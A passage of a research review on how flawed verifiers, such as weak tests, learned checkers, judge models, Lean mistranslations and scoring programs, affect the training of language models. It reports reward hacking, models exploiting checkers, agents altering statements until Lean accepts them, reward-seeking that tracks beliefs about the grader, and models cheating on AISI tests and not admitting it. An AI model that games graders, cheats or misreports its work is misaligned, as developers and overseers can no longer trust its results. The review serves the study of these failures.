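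The last row shows no consistent sign that the harm was concentrated in new tasks with weak tests. Even the positive Qwen result depended heavily on five tasks. The Llama model's share of verified wrong code is the least reliable of the three, because its audit was less thorough. The model's held-out MBPP results were also too uncertain to rule out a loss of 1.5 points.

The audit needs stronger tests for comparison, but it runs them on only one batch of programs. Its results can show which tasks to repair first, since 18 tasks accounted for about half of the false positives. Finding no false positives on a task is weaker evidence than finding some, because training later exposed false positives on 74 tasks that the audit had scored as clean.

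### Tests for real software tasks

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports a similar comparison with a 9-billion-parameter model and longer tasks from real software projects. The researchers confirmed that 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong. They then trained on 512 tasks with and without the added tests described earlier. The added tests covered 143 of the tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives.

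Three runs with the added tests scored 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than three runs without them, and both differences were well within the variation between runs. On the 143 tasks, the added tests lowered the training reward by about 13 points. Applying them afterward to patches from the runs without them lowered the reward by almost as much, so training with the added tests had barely taught the model to pass them. Both held-out benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so their scores cannot show whether the model wrote fewer of them.

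A larger repair gave a different result. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 tasks. For each task, the original tests had accepted a plausible but wrong patch. The model trained with strengthened tests solved 59.1% of held-out SWE-bench Verified problems at step 200, while training on the same tasks with the original tests never brought it above 55.5% through step 350. Most of the paper's comparisons have only one run per setting, so some of the gap could be chance.

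Every task in this experiment had a known weakness, whereas the added tests in the other study covered just over a quarter of the tasks. The training procedure may also have increased the harm. Liu and colleagues stopped using a task once all eight attempts at it had passed, so a weak test can end training on a task that the model has not solved. By step 250, they had dropped 40.9% of the tasks when training with the original tests, compared with 29.0% with the stronger tests.

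Tests that reject correct patches had a clearer effect in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had such a test. One task was to add a warning that a feature will be withdrawn. The task description did not give the wording, but the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only because of the wording.

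The researchers repaired or removed flawed tasks, then trained a model on 512 tasks from the audited collection. The model scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than after training on original tasks of similar difficulty. The two training sets shared only 314 tasks, so the gain may come partly from the replacement tasks.

Dropping the tasks that the untrained model never solved gave no comparable gain. Most of the flawed tasks this removed would have produced no GRPO updates anyway, because every attempt failed. The filter kept the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied about a fifth of the groups that did produce updates. Here, the model could not infer many of the hidden requirements from the task, whereas models in Egashira's experiments could often avoid systematic rejections by changing their style.

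### Rules and language models as checkers

Developers can also replace or supplement a fixed check with a language model. This might help in mathematics because fixed rules can reject correct answers written in a different form from the answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs that compare a model's answer with the key by fixed rules. About 99% or more of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, for example when an angle was in degrees and the key used radians. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models and on harder problem sets, and one program accepted only 47% of correct answers to a set of science questions.

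The researchers therefore used a hybrid checker, in which a language model reconsiders only the answers that the rules reject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several such checkers. The mathematics scores in the table are averages over six test sets at each run's best point, and the science score is for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Checker | Mathematics, first training set | Mathematics, second training set | Science |
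|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules plus a general 1.5B model | 57.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rules plus a published 1.5B checker | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules plus the researchers' fine-tuned 1.5B checker | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

Two of the language models improved on rules alone by 2 to 4 points. The researchers' own fine-tuned checker gave almost no benefit on the first training set and did worse than rules on the other two. Its science score was slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

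The fine-tuned checker's failure in training was not evident from its accuracy on fixed data. On answers to problems from the first training set, the hybrid with this checker had 98.3% precision and recognised 97.3% of correct answers, compared with 98.6% and 96.8% for the hybrid with the general model. In training, the fine-tuned checker's reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while rewards assigned by GPT-4o as an independent judge fell. The model had learned to produce outputs that the checker wrongly accepted, and the model's test accuracy then collapsed. The fixed data consisted of another model's ordinary answers, which are unlikely to include many such outputs.

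Huang and colleagues then gave a range of checkers deliberately misleading answers. Checkers that write out their reasoning before a verdict were generally easier to fool than those trained to give a verdict directly. The general model that had worked well in training was also vulnerable, so a successful run does not prove that a checker is robust, because the model being trained may not have found the weakness yet. In another run with a direct-verdict checker, the checker's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising.

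An exploratory follow-up to the MBPP experiment suggests another limit on learned checkers. Two large language models judged programs without running them, and each was scored on how often it rated a random correct program above a random false positive, where guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 89% and 79% on programs by the small trained models, but 62% and 64% on programs they had written themselves. They did no better on each other's programs, where each scored about 59%. A separate judge is therefore not necessarily better at catching subtle errors than the model that made them, at least for these two models.

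### Gains on the training questions only

A faulty checker can also do harm without any visible jump in reward. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The model being trained writes four answers to each question, and a separate, fixed Gemini model scores them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trains the first model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

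On MathVista, a set of math questions with images, this raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the questions used for training and 8.0 points on new ones. On MMMU, which covers many university subjects, the same method did not carry over. The table shows average changes for six combinations of three trained models and two judges.

| Source of the MMMU preferences | Questions used for training | New questions |
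|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | +3.5 points | −1.4 points |
| Judge's scores, confident choices only | +5.9 points | +1.0 points |
| Correct answers | +6.7 points | +0.8 points |

A developer who tracked accuracy only on the training questions would have seen steady improvement. Even correct preferences produced little gain on new questions, so the judge is not the only cause of the weak results there. The difference between the first and last rows, about 2.2 points on new questions, is a better estimate of the harm from the judge's errors.

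The decline is uncertain because 1.4 points is only about three questions on the 200-question held-out set, and most combinations had a single run. But a smaller test on ScienceQA, another set of questions with images, showed the same pattern, with a gain of 5.1 points on the training questions and a loss of 1.2 on new ones.

Lin separates the two causes with cosines between gradients. Fidelity, $F$, compares the update from the judge's preferences with the update from correct ones. Transferability, $T$, compares the correct update on the training questions with the correct update on new questions. A sufficiently small step is certain to help on new questions, as measured by the correct-preference objective, if

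$$\arccos F+\arccos T<90^\circ.$$

The two angles add up to the greatest possible angle between the actual update and the useful one. For one model on MathVista, they were about 41 and 39 degrees, which meets the condition. For a different model and judge on MMMU, they were about 68 and 72 degrees, so the condition gave no guarantee. Measured directly, the judge's update pointed slightly away from the useful direction (cosine −0.13). Lin reports no correction for sampling noise like the one Wilson and colleagues used, so the true angles may be smaller.

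The filter in the table's second row keeps a pair only if the judge gave the preferred answer a confidence of at least 0.9. For one model, this raised the share of preferred answers that were correct from 41% to 64%. Filtering by the difference between the two scores did not work, because a wrong answer can score far above an even worse one. On new questions, training with the confidence filter beat unfiltered training in all six combinations, but the filter cannot remove wrong answers to which the judge gave high confidence.

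### Scattered errors and shared features

The MBPP tests and the fine-tuned mathematics checker both accepted wrong outputs, but only the mathematics checker's scores diverged from the true score during training. The likely reason is that the mathematics checker accepts some outputs regardless of the question, such as the word "python" in Egashira's experiments, so a model can earn false rewards on any question by producing them. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task usually fails those for the next, so no single change in behaviour earns false rewards across many tasks. The mathematics checker's errors therefore have the coherence described earlier, which may explain why two hybrid checkers with nearly equal accuracy on fixed data had such different effects.

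The comparison does not isolate this cause, because the mathematics runs also used a larger model and far more samples per step, which gave the model more chances to find a weakness in the checker. None of these studies varied whether errors were scattered or shared while keeping the error rate, model and amount of training the same.

Scattered errors can still do harm. In *Arctic-SWE*, the tests had different weaknesses from task to task, yet repairing them was followed by a gain of several points. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), when the developers added programming problems with weak tests to the training set, test accuracy fell suddenly partway through training. When they added problems whose tests might reject correct code, accuracy levelled off early. Both experiments changed the problems as well as the tests, so they do not show how much of the damage came from the checker. But the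 sudden fall suggests that a long run can fail in a way that 400 or 800 steps on short tasks would not reveal.

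## Observations of proof checkers, automated search and large-scale training

The checkers in these experiments made mistakes partly because each looked at only some of the work, such as a final answer or a few test inputs. A proof checker examines every step, so it comes closer than any other check to rejecting every wrong output. Most of the evidence about proof checkers, automated search and the largest language models comes from systems that developers built for practical use. These systems are larger and more realistic than the controlled experiments, but their developers rarely train a second copy with a different check for comparison.

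### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. Checking one by hand would take far too long, so mathematicians use software called a proof assistant. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular one. Lean's library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

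Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. People and models usually build such objects with short commands called tactics, which reduce the current goal to simpler ones. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks that the finished object has the required type. If any step is invalid, the kernel rejects the whole proof, however convincing it looks.

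This guarantee has conditions, because a Lean file can compile with the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing, and it can declare new axioms. A careful check must look for both. The kernel can also contain bugs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions one that made Lean unsound. Lean's creator says in the talk *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel can still be trusted because it is small and other programs can recheck exported proofs.

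### How AlphaProof trains on accepted proofs

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns from proofs Lean has accepted. A version of the language model Gemini first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It wrote many versions of each, which gave about 80 million statements. AlphaProof then repeated these steps:

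1. A scheduler chooses a statement and randomly assigns the task of proving it or disproving it.
2. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics, and a search tries them in Lean until it finds a complete proof or uses up its budget.
3. The system discards failed attempts and keeps the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts.
4. The network trains to predict the tactics in the accepted proofs, along with some from human-written proofs.

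AlphaProof's proof checking is rejection sampling with a false positive rate of practically zero, so practically none of the accepted proofs are wrong, however low the model's success rate. The advantage over weaker filters is greatest on hard problems. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, a filter that accepts 5% of wrong answers yields a training set that is mostly wrong. AlphaProof can attempt a hard problem thousands of times with practically no wrong proofs passing the check.

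AlphaProof's scheduler favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and it allows a longer search after failures. But even with a perfect proof checker, statements that AlphaProof never settles contribute no proofs to training, and the scheduler eventually gives them lower priority.

AlphaProof improved steadily on held-out problems during training. With about two minutes of computation per problem, the trained system solved 33.2% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It solved 58.3% when it also trained on variants of each test problem, which took far more computation. At the 2024 IMO, it proved three of the five problems outside geometry. Experts translated these test problems by hand, so translation errors in the training data could not have inflated the scores.

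### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel compares a proof with the Lean statement, not with the problem a person had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The following translation looks similar, and the proof in its last line is valid:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) → p + q = n :=
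  ⟨0, 0, fun hp => absurd hp.1 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

The statement only requires two numbers that add up to n if both are prime, when it should require two primes that add up to n. The proof uses 0 for both numbers. Since 0 is not prime, the condition is never met and the statement holds automatically. Changing the arrow to ∧ ("and") would give the real conjecture, and this proof would fail.

A mistranslation can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows the variables to be zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a system like AlphaProof could correctly disprove it. Definitions can be wrong too. *Toward Automated Novelty Verification with Lean 4* (2026) describes a file that defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as `True`. The file compiled but contained nothing about congruent numbers.

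Before the 2024 olympiad, Lean experts judged AlphaProof's translator correct on 60% of 50 olympiad problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. On the olympiad set, it was correct on 81% of the algebra problems but only 33% of the combinatorics problems. The 80 million training statements therefore probably included many mistranslations.

Hubert and colleagues argue that mistranslated statements are still useful for training because each is a valid problem. If AlphaProof proves or disproves one, the proof is correct and its tactics are sound examples. A translation error therefore changes the mix of problems without adding false proofs to the training data. That could still harm training, for example by replacing hard combinatorics problems with trivial ones. Measuring this harm would require a second training run with only correct translations.

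The translator improved through a loop like STaR's. It translated problems for which experts had already written a Lean version, and a translation entered its training data if a low-compute version of AlphaProof could prove the two statements equal. This check could accept a translation with a different meaning. Under one of Lean's standard axioms, two statements are equal if each implies the other, which holds for any two true statements, so AlphaProof could prove them equal by proving each one separately. The low compute budget makes this unlikely for hard problems but not for easy ones.

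### How often translations go wrong

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One agent, based on GPT-5.2, had search tools and feedback from Lean. It produced 198 translations that compiled, and human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these had the wrong meaning. Feedback from Lean greatly increased the number that compiled, but nearly half of the additional translations failed the check for meaning. The agent had kept changing its code until Lean accepted it, and some of those changes altered the claim.

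The same pressure can arise while a system is looking for a proof. In *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents translated 20 research papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean, and every file compiled with complete proofs. After repeated failures, the agents could add an assumption that seemed to be missing from a statement. Sometimes this restored a condition that the source paper had stated elsewhere, but in one case the agents assumed key facts they should have proved. Experts judged 21 of the 494 items unfaithful to the papers, and all 21 came from seven papers.

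Some mistranslations can be detected without a human reader. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test on competition problems. The test caught 5.4% of all statements, or about 12% of those for which Lean accepted at least one answer. Two language models then judged 225 of the statements caught in these and related runs. Both called 17 of them faithful, and both changed their verdicts on all 17 after being told that Lean had accepted two answers.

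*LeanSide* (2026) checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts found mistranslations in fewer than 2% of the correct steps but in 19% of the incorrect ones, where a mistranslation could cause the system to accept a wrong step. Incorrect steps often would not compile as written, so the translator corrected them without being instructed to. If all the mistranslated incorrect steps passed, the whole check would have a false positive rate of 19%, even though the kernel made no errors.

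| Study | Translations examined | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hubert and colleagues | 50 olympiad problems | 40% |
| Hubert and colleagues | 50 Putnam problems | 36% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 198 textbook statements that compiled (GPT-5.2 agent) | At least 27% |
| *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* | Competition statements with at least one accepted answer | At least about 12% |
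| *LeanSide* | 117 incorrect student steps | 19% |
| *LeanSide* | 1,038 correct student steps | 2% |
| Bai and colleagues | 494 items with complete proofs | 4% |

Newer models seem to make far fewer of these errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each, compared with 21% of its own when it worked without tools. A closer review of the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected found real errors in only four, though one of the two reviewing models was Claude Opus 5.5, which was partly grading its own translations. Lean gave the review some independent support by proving nine pairs of translations equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded the two in each pair differently.

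*M2F* (2026) describes a system for translating whole textbooks and papers. It does not rely on such reviewers for the final decision, because they may miss the same errors as the translator. Instead, a human expert compares every statement with its source.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena notes that the three withdrawn ones did not.

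Lean would have rejected the faulty argument if someone had formalised it. However, the withdrawals are very weak evidence about how checked papers compare with unchecked ones. All three stem from one mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, since some proofs are easier to formalise than others.

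The presence of Lean code also doesn't mean that Lean has checked the main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that in about 38 cases (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists a group of nine related manuscripts. Four of them had Lean code, which covered only supporting lemmas. In another group, the companion papers had Lean code but the main result had none.

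Even when the code does state the main theorem, confirming this can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. A wrong definition might well have made the theorem false, as it did in the version of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the Goldbach example shows that a wrong statement can also be easier to prove.

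### Search against a scoring program

Automated search uses a different kind of external check, a program that scores each candidate. In AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites a short program that constructs a mathematical object. The scoring program rates the result, and the search continues from the higher-scoring programs. The search does not change the language model's parameters.

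Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to problems where the goal is to find an object with good numerical properties, such as one that gives a better constant in an inequality. AlphaEvolve matched or improved the best known results on a number of long-standing problems. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

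Only the scoring program defines the task. In an example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the search looks for centres of circles that make their radius as large as possible. The scoring program rejects malformed output, computes the radius and may subtract a small penalty for numerical instability. Because no other part of the loop depends on geometry, mathematicians must design a score that reflects the problem they intend. They must also prove any general theorem that the constructions suggest.

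A scoring program can accept a wrong answer if it tests a function at too few points. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, but the program tests it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function $-\sin^2(100\pi x)$ passes because it is zero at every test point, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them. One repair is to limit the function's slope and require a safety margin. If the slope stays between −2 and 2, the function can change by at most 0.01 between any point and the nearest test point. A value of at least 0.01 at every test point then guarantees that the function is never negative.

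Search makes rare flaws like this matter more, because it selects for high scores. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 gets an undeserved top score. An audit of 100 random candidates would miss the flaw 99% of the time. A search that tried 50,000 random candidates would have a 99% chance of finding the flaw, and would then report a flawed candidate as the best result. A search that builds on its highest-scoring candidates could find the flaw much sooner.

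An automated search usually produces one explicit object, which mathematicians can recheck with exact arithmetic or a formal proof. If the object fails the check, they lose the time spent on the search and can fix the scoring program before trying again. A flawed score used as a training reward, however, changes the model itself and may affect its answers to other problems.

### Large models and their graders

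A large model trained against automatic checks on many kinds of tasks can learn to work out what the grader rewards, a strategy that works on all of them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They point out that it is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Even a grader that made no mistakes during training therefore could not tell them apart.

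Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs to separate what a grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers did this with an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training.

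| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use, showed a similar trend on average across 14 coding tests, although its strength varied between tests. When the documents contrasted users with developers and did not mention the grader, the models' preferences changed much less over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

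The comparison shows that the tendency grew during training, but not which part of the training caused it. No matching run used more accurate graders, so it is unclear whether errors in the rewards contributed. Outside researchers cannot examine the training tasks to find out. The models also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

Evidence from another model links the tendency more directly to faulty rewards. Changing the beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and by 86 points in a version trained specifically to cheat on tests for reward.

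Højmark and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and others' 2025 Anthropic study of production training as evidence that training on open reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) makes models behave worse on unfamiliar prompts as well. False positives on one set of tasks could therefore affect behaviour on tasks where the checker is accurate or where there is no checker. A remedy called inoculation prompting narrows the gap between what the training prompts ask for and what the grader rewards, but it prevents only part of the harm.

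Released models also cheat in tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions instead of following the intended path to a solution.

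Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for checking. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

These tests do not show what happened in training. A model might cheat often because its graders rewarded cheating, because its safety training was weak, or because it misread the rules of the test. A developer could test these explanations by training copies of one model with different graders and comparing how often the copies cheat.
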